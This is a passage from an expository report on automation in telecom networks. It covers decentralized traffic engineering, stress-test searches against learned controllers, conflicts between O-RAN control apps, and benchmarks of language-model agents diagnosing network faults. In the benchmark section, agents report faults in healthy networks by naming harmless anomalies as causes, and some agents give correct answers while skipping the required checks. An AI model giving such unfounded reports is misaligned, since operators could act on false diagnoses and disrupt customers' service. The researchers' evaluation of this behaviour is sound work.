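Small input errors can also cause congestion when they differ from one controller to another. This happens with conventional automation. Large cloud providers have begun to divide their backbones into slices, each with its own controller, so that one faulty controller can't bring down the whole network. To keep faults from spreading, the controllers don't share their measurements. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, studied the side effects of this design in a large commercial cloud network.

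Each controller polls hundreds of routers for traffic counts. The counts arrive at slightly different times, busy routers drop some of them, and forecasting adds more errors. For a quarter of all pairs of sites, two controllers' estimates of demand in the same interval differed by more than 10%. The resulting plans could differ by almost 80% in places. Devraj and colleagues found that this mismatch can load links 30% beyond their capacity.

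In one example, 150 Gbit/s must cross the network by two routes. The controller near the source sends 100 Gbit/s over the first route and 50 over the second. The controller for the next stretch has a slightly different estimate and plans for 50 on the first and 100 on the second. A router halfway along the first route therefore receives 100 Gbit/s, but its own controller has set aside capacity for only 50. Either plan would have worked if both controllers had followed it.

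Small differences in the input can produce such different plans because traffic engineering is normally a linear program, in which the goal and the limits are sums of the unknowns with fixed coefficients. The permitted plans form a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and the solver typically picks a corner. Often several corners are equally good or nearly so, and a tiny change in demand can move the answer from one to another.

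SYMPHONY, the method that Devraj and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the goal:

λ Σ *u*(*e*)²,

where *u*(*e*) is the utilisation of link *e* and λ is a small constant. Suppose two links can share a load that would fill one of them. Using a single link gives 1² + 0² = 1, and an even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Without the squares, both sums would be 1 and the solver would have no reason to choose between them. With the squares, the best plan is a single point that moves gradually as demand changes, so controllers with similar estimates arrive at similar plans without communicating.

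Devraj and colleagues prove that the change in the plan is at most a constant times the change in demand. The proof requires the link loads to determine the path shares uniquely, which is impossible when a network has more paths than links. In the invented case of flows A and B, the penalty rules out putting everything on one link, but it is the same for both ways of loading each link with 4.5 Gbit/s. The paper describes extra terms that would make the path shares unique. The researchers left these terms out of their tests as unnecessary in practice, so the proof doesn't explain the good results, which are experimental evidence only.

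The tests simulated four networks, three with demand data from other sources and one with synthetic traffic. They based the disagreements between controllers on measurements from a live network. When the goal was to maximize the traffic carried, SYMPHONY on average sent no traffic beyond link capacity. Its worst-case excess was one-fourteenth of that under BlastShield, an existing design for sliced networks. On the content provider's backbone, which supplied six months of recorded demand, SYMPHONY still carried at least 99.5% of the traffic that a perfectly informed central controller would have carried.

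Devraj and colleagues compared SYMPHONY with DOTE on the same backbone. They trained a separate DOTE model for each slice on 300 consecutive demand matrices, altered to imitate that slice's measurement errors. They then tested both methods on 100 later matrices, chosen in two ways. One set was a random sample, to represent typical demand, and the other contained the matrices furthest from the training data by Euclidean distance.

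| Goal | Typical demand | Demand least like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the most traffic | SYMPHONY better | SYMPHONY better |
| Minimise maximum link utilisation | about equal | SYMPHONY better |

The second row is the clearest sign of distribution shift. With the same model and the same goal, DOTE kept pace on familiar traffic but fell behind on unfamiliar traffic. SYMPHONY has no training data and works only from the current estimate of demand, but an operator who got that estimate from a trained forecaster would reintroduce the risk of distribution shift.

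The comparison probably understates how well DOTE can perform. Perry and colleagues designed DOTE for a single central controller and trained it on tens of thousands of matrices. A model trained on only 300 consecutive intervals misses most of the year's variation, and more data might narrow the gap. The test is stronger evidence that a model trained on so little data is fragile than that all learned traffic engineering is.

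### Searching for the worst traffic

Picking the least familiar traffic matrices from a record finds only bad cases that have already happened. Another approach is to construct traffic on which the model does as badly as possible. Researchers call such inputs adversarial even when there is no attacker. The search is a stress test, and a fibre cut or a popular broadcast could in principle produce the same traffic.

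In 2024, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, built a search that needs only partial knowledge of the system under test. Like DOTE's training, the search uses slopes, but it holds the model fixed and changes the traffic to widen the gap between the model's result and the optimum. They found that a learned traffic-engineering system, then among the best available, could do six times worse than the optimum, which was far worse than its designers had found in their own tests. Schapira also worked on DOTE, so the finding came from within the field.

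Slopes aren't always available. An operator may reach a language model only through a supplier's interface, and some systems add a repair step through which slopes are hard to follow. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, present a tool called LENS that needs only to submit traffic and read the answer. It uses reinforcement learning to do the searching. For a traffic matrix *I*, the score is

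*R*(*I*) = *Q*opt(*I*) − *Q*model(*I*),

the amount of traffic that an exact optimiser would deliver minus the amount that the model delivers. LENS starts from an ordinary matrix and edits several demands at a time. Over many attempts it learns which kinds of edit raise the score.

Networks have so many pairs of sites that a plain search tends to find the rough pattern of a bad case and then stall. LENS therefore searches in stages. After each stage, it replaces one demand at a time with other permitted values and measures the average drop in the score. If the drop is large, that demand is essential to the bad case, so LENS fixes its value and continues searching over the others. In tests on traffic engineering and computing jobs, LENS found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger with this refinement than without it.

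Alizadeh and colleagues applied LENS to two learned controllers on the map of B4, Google's backbone. LMTE uses a language model to process recent traffic and turns the result into the share of traffic each path should carry, but it is not an agent. Teal combines a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional step that repairs shares that would break the network's limits. Both passed their ordinary tests with more than 99.5% accuracy. The losses in the table are the traffic that the optimiser would have delivered but the controller did not, as a percentage of the total capacity of all links.

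| Controller | Worst loss found, any traffic | Worst loss found, traffic within training limits |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

The losses are at least this large relative to deliverable traffic, because every unit of traffic uses capacity on at least one link, so even the optimiser can't deliver more than the total capacity. Teal's result is notable because Teal has a repair step, which can make a bad set of shares fit within the links' capacity but leaves the traffic that no longer fits undelivered.

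There is little reason to think an operator would ever see the traffic that LENS found for the first column. For the second, LENS kept every demand below the largest in the training data and the total below the largest total. After each edit, it moved the matrix to the nearest one within those limits. These limits would exclude the surge in the invented case, where B's 8 Gbit/s is more than any flow had carried before and the total of 14 Gbit/s is also a record. The models therefore lost 9% to 15% without any record volumes, only because the traffic was arranged in an unfamiliar way.

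The limits still allow odd traffic patterns. If the same cap applies to every pair, as the description suggests, LENS can give two minor sites a demand that only the busiest pair ever had. The training traffic was also synthetic, generated by a gravity model that makes the traffic between two sites proportional to the product of their sizes. Real traffic is less regular. LENS can also restrict how many pairs are active and how far apart they are, which would bring the search closer to a particular operator's network, but the only limits reported for LMTE and Teal were the two caps.

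In a related test, a language model assigned graphics processors to computing jobs, and LENS had to meet a stricter limit by staying close to examples in the training data. The largest loss on the ordinary test set was 4 units of throughput, but LENS found a loss of more than 100. At least for that model, staying near familiar inputs evidently doesn't guarantee a good answer.

Searches of this kind can also expose faults in how several models work together. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) examines production software that places virtual machines on servers using separate predictions of processor use, memory use and lifetime. Its search treats the predictions and the placement rule as one system, and found scenarios up to four times worse than the cloud operator's own evaluator did. A telecom operator that forecasts traffic, faults and energy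 use with separate models could miss similar scenarios, though the paper did not study telecom routing.

Conventional methods can also have bad worst cases. LENS found a large gap in demand pinning, a hand-written method that sends small flows by the shortest path and optimises only the rest. *CCLab* (2026) studied congestion control, where software sets how fast each sender transmits, and searched for changes in available bandwidth that caused long queues and poor use of the link. It found such changes for every controller tested, but the learned controllers lost less performance in their worst cases than the conventional ones. This finding may not apply to routing, which is a different task with slower feedback. It is still a good reason to run the same search on the conventional method before attributing a model's worst case to learning.

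### From simulations to live networks

In simulation, unlike on a live network, researchers can run two controllers on exactly the same traffic and compute the best possible result for each interval. They can also test dangerous inputs without cutting anyone off. If a search finds traffic for which a fixed model assigns bad shares, the model will assign the same shares when that traffic occurs in service. The search doesn't establish whether such traffic will occur or how much customers would suffer.

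The searches don't show how often failures occur, because they find the worst of many constructed cases without measuring how often such a case arises. Ordinary test sets also provide weaker evidence about rare events than they seem to. Suppose a controller runs for 30 days, or 8,640 five-minute intervals, without a failure. By a standard rule of thumb, if the intervals are independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of intervals, which here is one failure per 2,880 intervals, or one every ten days. Neighbouring intervals resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker still, and it applies only while traffic stays like the traffic in the test.

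Replayed traffic also leaves out how traffic responds to routing decisions. Perry and colleagues treat the demand in each interval as fixed, whatever shares the model chooses. This kind of replay can't reproduce routing oscillations or retry storms, and it may overestimate or underestimate losses. Interval averages also hide short overloads. A link that receives traffic at 50% of its capacity for four minutes and 150% for one minute has an average load of 70%, the same as with the even split in the invented case.

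Operators still have little live experience to compare with the simulations. Devraj and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deep learning had not yet reached production use in traffic engineering, and gave poor generalisation and limited interpretability as reasons for operators' reluctance. They measured real disagreements between controllers, but those controllers were conventional.

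## Experiments with several controllers in one mobile network

Devraj and colleagues measured backbone controllers that all had the same goal and still produced conflicting plans. In a radio access network, control programs often have different goals. One may lower a base station's power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage. Nearly all the evidence on such conflicts comes from simulations and small testbeds. Some of these experiments used learned controllers, but in the only one with real phones, the controllers followed simple rules.

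### Applications that share a base station

Traditionally, one supplier provides both a base station and the software that tunes it. Open radio access networks, which follow the O-RAN Alliance's specifications, separate the two. The operator installs control applications from different suppliers on a common platform, and the applications send settings to the base stations. Some, called xApps, complete a control loop in 10 milliseconds to one second. Others, called rApps, take longer than a second and handle tasks such as setting policies and training models.

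Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, reviewed 106 papers on what happens when such applications interfere with each other. They use the O-RAN Alliance's three types of conflict:

- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power and the other lowers it. The later command replaces the earlier one, and the first application gets no notice of the change.
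- In an indirect conflict, the applications change different parameters that have a known effect on the same thing. Tilting an antenna and changing a handover threshold both move the border between two cells, so two sensible adjustments can together move it too far.
- In an implicit conflict, one application's change harms another's results through a link that nobody registered in advance. An energy-saving application switches off one of a cell's frequency carriers, for instance, and the application responsible for service quality measures falling speeds without any information about the cause.

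Researchers draw the line between the last two types differently. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the official definitions for not making the distinction clear. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) describes a conflict as implicit when one application changes a cell's bandwidth and so alters how many resource blocks (units of radio capacity) another can hand out. A radio engineer could easily have predicted that link. The important question for an operator is whether somebody listed the link before the applications went into service, because software can check only listed links.

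### Load balancing against handover optimisation

Similar conflicts appeared in 4G networks, before open radio access networks existed. Suppliers added self-organising functions that tuned cells without an engineer, at first using conventional automation. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Mobility Load Balancing SON in LTE Networks* (2014) describes how one of them, mobility load balancing, adapts handover settings. Another, mobility robustness optimisation, changes the same settings to keep moving phones connected. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), it mainly adjusts an offset between each pair of neighbouring cells, which makes a handover from one to the other happen earlier or later.

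The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes two ways load balancing and handover optimisation can clash. If both write the same offset, load balancing changes it to empty a crowded cell and handover optimisation changes it back to prevent premature handovers. Neither function achieves its intended result, so both repeat their change in the next cycle. They can also clash when one function's changes affect what the other measures. Earlier handovers cause more dropped connections, so handover optimisation tightens its thresholds. Phones can then no longer move out of the crowded cell, and load balancing starts again.

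In an invented example of how this can affect one phone, the phone receives cell A 2 decibels more strongly than cell B. Normally it changes cells only if the other is at least 3 decibels stronger, so it stays on A. When A becomes crowded, load balancing starts moving phones to B even if B is up to 3 decibels weaker, and this phone moves. Meanwhile, handover optimisation finds that phones on B are losing weak connections, and lets them return to A if A is at least 1 decibel stronger. This phone, like every other that receives A between 1 and 3 decibels more strongly than B, now meets the condition for leaving whichever cell it is on. Each handover briefly interrupts the phone's data.

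A supplier that writes both functions can design them to prevent this. For example, a 2018 proposal by Huang and Chen, included in the survey, lets load balancing change the offset only within bounds that are safe for handovers. Prevention is harder when the applications come from competing suppliers who keep their code private. According to Wadud and colleagues, it is harder still when each application learns the effects of its settings from data, because engineers can't list the conflicts in advance and applications trained separately may adopt policies that work well alone but badly together.

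### A cell that keeps switching off and on

Energy saving creates a simple conflict of this kind. Suppose two neighbouring cells can each serve 100 users and hold 75 and 28. Every five minutes, an energy-saving application switches off any cell with fewer than 30 users. The 28 users move to the other cell, which now has 103 and is over its limit. A minute later, a second application detects the overload and switches the smaller cell back on. The 28 users return to it because it is their nearest cell, and at the next check the energy-saving application switches it off again. Every hour, the larger cell is overloaded for 12 minutes and the smaller one switches on or off 24 times.

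Both applications follow their rules correctly, and a test of the energy-saving application beside a half-empty neighbouring cell would find nothing wrong. The conflict is direct because both applications write the same on/off setting. However, their commands arrive minutes apart, so software that compares only simultaneous requests would miss the conflict.

If the cell had to stay on for 30 minutes after waking, the overload would fall to under two minutes per hour, but the cycle would continue. A better rule would be to check whether one cell could handle the users of both before switching the other off. The total here is 103, which is more than one cell can handle, so both would stay on.

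Recent designs include waiting periods for this reason. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) blocks further changes to a cell and its neighbours for a fixed time after each switch. If outages exceed the operator's target and some cells have changed state twice within a short time, an rApp makes switch-offs less likely. In *ONDT* (2026), a trained model decides when to switch a cell off, and a check on users' speeds decides when to switch it back on. Both act only after measurements have been stable for a set period. This design saved about 35% of energy in a virtual test network, but throughput outage still rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

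*Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) reports a milder trade-off. In a test with several suppliers' products, an energy-saving rApp worked alongside a traffic-steering xApp. Energy use on the cells' extra carriers fell by about 25%, and accessibility stayed at 99.999%. Accessibility only measures whether phones can connect, so users' speeds could still have fallen.

### How much service suffers

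Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, measured a direct conflict over the air, with one indoor base station and three Samsung phones. The base station divided its capacity between two slices, A for priority users and B for everyone else. Two rule-based xApps each set this division every ten seconds. One always split the capacity equally, and the other gave slice A the average of 50% and the percentage of phones in that slice.

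With one phone on each slice, the xApps agreed on 50% each. After a minute a third phone joined slice A, which then had two-thirds of the phones, and the second rule gave it

(2/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 58%.

From then on, the xApps kept overwriting each other's settings, which made download speeds erratic but not much slower on average. In ten runs without coordination, the standard deviation of a phone's download speed averaged 2.96 Mbit/s. In ten runs in which the platform always rejected the equal-split xApp's conflicting commands, it averaged 0.65 Mbit/s, a fall of 78%. Mean speed was 14.2 Mbit/s without coordination and 15.1 Mbit/s with it, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

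In the worst run, the phone on slice B had speeds that swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s. The rules alone would have varied the slice's share of capacity between 42% and 50%, which should change the speed by only about a fifth. Something in the testbed probably amplified the effect of the conflict. However, speeds were steadier in the runs with coordination, which supports the researchers' view that the conflict triggered the swings.

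In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) also found a loss of average speed in a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 users. A coverage xApp requested more transmit power when signals were weak, and an energy-saving xApp requested less. The researchers compared three policies: carrying out every request, always favouring coverage, and using a "triage" layer that decided case by case whether to step in. The last column of the table shows how often the signal was below the operator's target when a decision was due.

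| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Radio energy (joules) | Signal below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out every request | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Always favour coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Throughput without coordination was 11% lower than with the fixed priority and 15% lower than with triage. The researchers did not run either xApp alone, so the figures measure the gain from coordination but not the full loss from the conflict. Even with the best policy, the signal was below target at more than half of the decisions.

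Learned controllers can conflict in the same way. In the PandORA experiments, which the survey covers, Tsampazi and colleagues found that separately trained policies often clashed when they ran together in emulated networks. They did not test any way to resolve the clashes during operation.

### How early software can detect a conflict

Operators can first check for conflicts before the applications go into service. PACIFISTA, a framework from Northeastern University and its partners, runs each application alone in a test network and records how often it chooses each setting and the resulting performance. It then compares the records of two applications and gives the pair a severity score from 0 to 1. If one application usually assigns few resource blocks and the other many, their distributions barely overlap and the score for that setting is high. The operator can refuse to run pairs that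 score above a chosen limit. The tests of PACIFISTA used eight xApps with one base station and six users.

The score measures how different the applications are, but an operator also needs to know how much service would suffer. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate this from the same records. Their reasoning is that the latest command to a shared parameter stays in force until the next one, so an application that sends commands more often has more influence. If application *i* sends a command every τ*i* seconds, its weight is

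*w*i = (1/τ*i*) / Σ(1/τ*j*),

where the sum covers all the applications. With intervals of 0.1 and 5 seconds, the faster application gets 98% of the weight and largely determines the setting. With equal intervals, the network can swing between the two. Small timing differences matter too. If both applications send a command every second but one always sends a moment after the other, the earlier command is in force only for that moment.

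The researchers tested the method on Colosseum, a testbed that emulates radio channels, with one base station and three users moving through a model of central Rome. One xApp removed resource blocks to save energy and the other added them to raise throughput. They report accurate forecasts for timing combinations they had not used when collecting the records.

The method assumes that neither application's decisions depend much on the other's. This assumption fails in the invented example of the two cells, where the second application acts only because the first has switched a cell off. If the second application ran alone, its record would be empty. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) points out more generally that methods used before deployment depend on how faithful such offline records are.

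A framework that Adamczyk and Kliks proposed in 2023 intercepts every command just before it reaches the base station. It finds direct conflicts by checking whether two commands have the same target, and indirect ones by consulting a list of parameters with shared effects. No list covers implicit conflicts, so the framework can detect them only after service worsens. According to the survey, the detector for implicit conflicts was still untested.

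Several groups have trained neural networks to recognise conflicts from measurements, mostly on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. In a live network, a surge in traffic or a change in radio conditions can produce the same drop in performance as a conflict. Wadud and colleagues found no study that had detected, diagnosed and repaired an implicit conflict on a physical testbed and then confirmed recovery.

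### What the remedies achieve and cost

A priority rule is the simplest remedy, and it stabilised the three-phone testbed, but the lower-priority application stops doing its job whenever the two conflict. How much this matters depends on which application has priority. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), an energy-saving xApp set a base station's power to 3 dBm, about 2 milliwatts, and a handover xApp then set it to 50 dBm, or 100 watts. Favouring the energy-saving xApp improved energy efficiency, while favouring the handover xApp or using a compromise setting reduced link failures.

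Compromises can go wrong, however. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar dispute over power in a group of seven cells. Total throughput fell at some power settings between the two requests, because the extra interference outweighed the stronger signal, and partly recovered at full power. The researchers scored each method by how far it fell short of the best possible balance of throughput and energy, averaged over a range of operator priorities.

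| Method | Shortfall (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| Digital twin with an error check | 0.017 |
| Always the low-power request | 0.046 |
| Always the midpoint | 0.053 |
| Digital twin alone | 0.159 |
| Always the high-power request | 0.665 |

The digital twin predicted the result of each possible setting and chose the best. It did worse on average than always choosing low power, because the tests included twins that had drifted from the real network. With a large drift, in a case where the operator gave energy little weight, following the twin reduced throughput to about 53 Mbit/s. The version with an error check returned to the best setting already tried on the network whenever recent predictions had been poor, which kept throughput near 64 Mbit/s. In these tests the twin always started out accurate and developed only one kind of error, a wrong value for the neighbouring cells' power, but an operator's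 twin could be wrong in many other ways.

The triage layer needs only a simple forecast. In its first test, the forecast was that 1 decibel more power gives 1 decibel more signal, with a margin of error of 3.36 decibels based on past errors. If the signal would stay above the target even at the low end of that margin, both requests go through. If it would miss the target even at the high end, the layer shrinks or blocks the power cut. Otherwise the layer delays the cut for up to a second and waits for new measurements. It made 30% fewer full interventions than the fixed priority did, but it still changed or delayed about 95% of the conflicting requests. The operator must supply a tested forecast and a target for every combination of parameter and performance measure that it wants to protect.

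A coordinating layer may also depend on suppliers' cooperation. In a design from O-RAN SC, the community that writes open-source software for these networks, an xApp requests guidance from a conflict manager before it acts. An xApp that never makes the request gets no guidance. Adamczyk and Kliks proposed intercepting commands, which avoids this problem.

Joint training addresses the conflict earlier, while the applications are still learning. In simulations by Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, one application set power and another assigned resource blocks, and the two performed better when trained together than separately. However, jointly trained applications have to exchange information, and training becomes harder as their number grows. Erdöl and colleagues instead merged trained xApps into a single model, which needs retraining whenever the operator adds another xApp. Competing suppliers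 may not agree to either arrangement. Cinemre (2025) avoids retraining by using a scheduler to choose which ready-made xApps run in the current conditions, but the operator loses the benefit of the others while they are off.

Testing applications in pairs needs no access to their code, but ten applications form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and varying the timing or traffic adds more tests. Tests of pairs can also miss conflicts that occur only when three applications run together. Recording each application alone, as PACIFISTA does, takes only fifty sets of tests for fifty applications, but it misses conflicts that arise from their reactions to each other.

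### Conflicts in commercial networks

The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes no conflict of this kind in a commercial network. All the studies of self-organising networks it covers are simulations. Of the 71 papers on open radio access networks, 41 use simulations, 19 use testbeds or working controllers, and 5 analyse recorded data. Armstrong and colleagues at Ericsson came closest to commercial operation. They used an operator's records from about 800 cells to predict the effects of changing settings, but did not control the live network.

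The survey covers research papers, so it would miss a conflict that appeared only in an operator's incident records. Operators have long run functions that could conflict, such as rule-based handover optimisation in commercial 4G networks. Their staff could also fail to recognise a conflict. In the invented example, staff who checked only performance figures would see brief, repeated congestion in a cell, and they would need both applications' command logs to trace it to the switching.

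## Tests of AI that diagnoses and repairs faults

Operators have begun to give language-model agents typical fault-management jobs, such as tracing a congested cell to two applications that undo each other's commands. Nearly all the evidence on how well agents do these jobs comes from experiments. Researchers run the agents on emulated networks, in which real routing software runs on virtual devices, or let them query data recorded from real equipment.

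### From alarm to repair

In a hypothetical example, a router that connects 40 base stations to the core loses power. Monitoring software receives alarms about all 40 stations, groups them into one event, identifies the router as the cause and moves the stations' traffic to a standby router. Hand-written rules, trained models or language models can make the diagnosis, and *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026) compares the three approaches. *TN-AutoRCA* (2025) presents a test set, built on real-world data, for tracing telecom alarms to their root cause.

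An error at any step can affect customers. If a station stops serving phones but keeps reporting that it is healthy, the software misses the fault and nobody starts a repair until customers complain. A false alarm does harm when it leads to an unnecessary action, such as restarting a working station.

Software can group too few alarms together or too many. If it treats the 40 alarms as 40 separate faults, it may restart 40 healthy stations while the router stays down. If it includes an alarm from an unrelated fault, it may close the case once the router is working again and leave the other fault unrepaired.

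A wrong diagnosis prolongs the outage, and the repair that follows may disturb equipment that was working. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. For example, moving the traffic of 40 more stations to a standby router that is already busy may overload it and cut off the customers it was serving.

### Why false alarms can outnumber faults

Most base stations work on any given day, so even a small error rate among the healthy ones produces many false alarms. Suppose an operator has 10,000 stations, of which 10 are faulty on a given day. A detector catches 95% of the faulty stations and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is the same for a hand-written threshold and a trained model:

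- true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- share of alarms that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

If each alarm triggers a five-minute restart, healthy stations lose about 500 minutes of service a day. If a restart always cures a faulty station and all stations are equally busy, the 9.5 cures a day must save an average of about 53 minutes of outage each to make up for that loss. Where engineers would have fixed the fault within half an hour, customers would be better off without the automatic restarts.

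The 1% false alarm rate also has to cover a whole day, not a single check. A detector that checks every five minutes and wrongly flags 1% of healthy stations each time would raise nearly 29,000 false alarms a day.

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one healthy station in a thousand per day. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more faults. Another option is to require a second measurement before acting. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, only one healthy station a day fails both, while about nine of the ten faulty stations do, so nine alarms in ten are right. In practice the errors are rarely independent. For example, if a nearby concert causes unusual traffic at a station, the second measurement will probably look just as unusual.

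### Agents on healthy networks

A language-model agent could do the second check if it can conclude that nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. In each of 200 scenarios, the agent received a trouble ticket, ran diagnostic commands and reported whether there was a fault, where it was and what had caused it. In 72 of the scenarios, the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken. One of these tickets was about a gateway that supposedly kept dropping out, but a computer at that site could reach it without losing any packets.

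Two of the three agents, Claude Code and SADE, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SADE also had troubleshooting playbooks. The third, ReAct, ran on GPT-5 and alternated between reasoning and running commands. The table shows the share of completed runs in which each agent reported a fault in a healthy network.

| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
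| Non-technical and vague | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Non-technical, no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The first and last rows average 17% and 47%. Claude Code's 74% overstates how much it differs from the others, because it ran out of turns in nearly half of those runs. About 38% of all its runs on such tickets ended in a false report, compared with about 31% for SADE and 41% for ReAct.

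The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found a harmless anomaly to name as the cause. On the standard tickets, SADE's reasoning was the best supported by evidence, yet it made the most false reports. Tseng and colleagues think its playbooks gave it more things to find.

Mistaken tickets did much less harm when there was a real fault, which leaves symptoms that contradict the ticket. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause.

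An agent with these weaknesses could still be useful. If it confirmed all the true alarms in the base-station example and 17% of the 100 false ones, restarts would put healthy stations out of service for a total of 85 minutes a day instead of 500. But only about 36% of the confirmed alarms would be true. The rate of wrong confirmations could also differ between automatic alarms and tickets written by people.

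### Finding the cause

Every incident in the older benchmark NIKA contains a fault, so an agent that always reported one would get full marks for detection. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark's 640 incidents in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, covering 54 kinds of problem, from broken links to overloaded servers. They ran three models on 150 of the incidents and published the scores in December 2025.

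| Model | Detected a fault | Found its location | Found its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but had much more trouble when several users or programs competed for the same resource. It tended to give a vague explanation such as "transient congestion", even when corrupted packets and growing queues indicated a more specific cause. An operator who accepted that explanation might wait for the congestion to pass while the fault continued.

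The GPT-5 agent did far better in FaulT-Bench than in NIKA, scoring 0.94 when the fault was real and the ticket was accurate. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because FaulT-Bench gives partial credit and uses a different mix of faults. The ticket probably helped too, since agents in NIKA start without a user's description of the problem.

The GSMA, the association of mobile operators, runs more telecom-specific tests. Its Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks 2.0, which GSMA (2025) presented that October, cover troubleshooting and standards. Khalifa University (2025), a project partner, also lists telecom mathematics and turning an operator's request into a configuration as test areas. In the first results, a Gemma model that AT&T had fine-tuned for telecoms led the troubleshooting test, TeleLogs. GSMA found that every model scored low on the configuration test, TeleYAML. GSMA's later announcement,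 *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, ranks AT&T's newer telecom model first overall, followed by two other models adapted to the industry.

A model's general knowledge of telecoms is a poor guide to its troubleshooting ability. In the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, the small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 78% on questions about telecoms and 38% on TeleLogs, a troubleshooting test, with both scores dated 11 January 2026. It found the cause of only 5.5% of incidents in NIKA, where it had to decide which measurements to take. TeleLogs and NIKA test different faults, which may account for part of the gap between the 38% and the 5.5%.

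*CTBench* (2026) is probably the closest test to an operator's daily work. Yan, Dai and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, built it from maintenance cases with equipment from several suppliers. Fifteen engineers with an average of about 20 years' experience wrote the tasks, and others solved them without seeing the answers. The AI agents typed commands and received recorded output from real devices. In 126 tasks, they had to name every faulty device, the affected part and the cause. In another 108, they had to reconstruct the route that traffic takes. The scores date from August 2026.

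| Agent and model | Root cause fully correct | Route fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Hermes Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| Engineers | 81.0% | 96.3% |

The agents were better at naming the type of fault than at finding the device that had it. Sometimes they found the right area of the network but not the exact device or part. Repairing the wrong device would leave the fault in place and might interrupt service for other customers.

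No agent solved more than 11% of the tasks in the most common category, interface and link faults. These tasks averaged about two shut-down interfaces, and an answer counted only if it listed them all, which may partly explain the low scores. An operator who acted on an incomplete list would restore one link and leave another down.

GPT-5.5 got 60 root causes right, but in 47 of those tasks it skipped at least one check that the engineers considered necessary. The benchmark recognises only one set of checks per task, so other good evidence may have supported some of these answers. In March 2026, *Cloud-OpsBench* tested eleven models on 754 faults in cloud systems. There too, agents could name the right component and type of fault without completing the chain of evidence. This makes it hard for an engineer who has to approve a repair to know whether the diagnosis was a lucky guess.

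### From diagnosis to repair

Tseng and colleagues also scored the repairs that agents proposed. With accurate tickets, the average was 0.95 out of 1, but the agents only described the repairs, and another language model judged the descriptions. Results were much worse in a stricter test from July 2026, *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), which requires the agent to name both an operation and its target. In one case, a shopping-cart program fails because it can't look up the address of another program it needs, and restarting the cart program doesn't repair the lookup. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents in the stricter test still received an invalid recovery action.

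Agents also have trouble carrying out changes that involve several devices. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 480 configuration tasks on emulated networks running router suppliers' own software. The agents could read and change settings, run checks and wait before submitting their work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, and agents had to pass every test to complete a task. Agents built on the best models solved many tasks, but those built on weaker models often ignored details in the instructions, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected reply from a device. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, April 2026) reported a similar pattern for four agents, which managed basic tasks but lost coherence on expert-level ones.

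### Whether the agent broke something on the way

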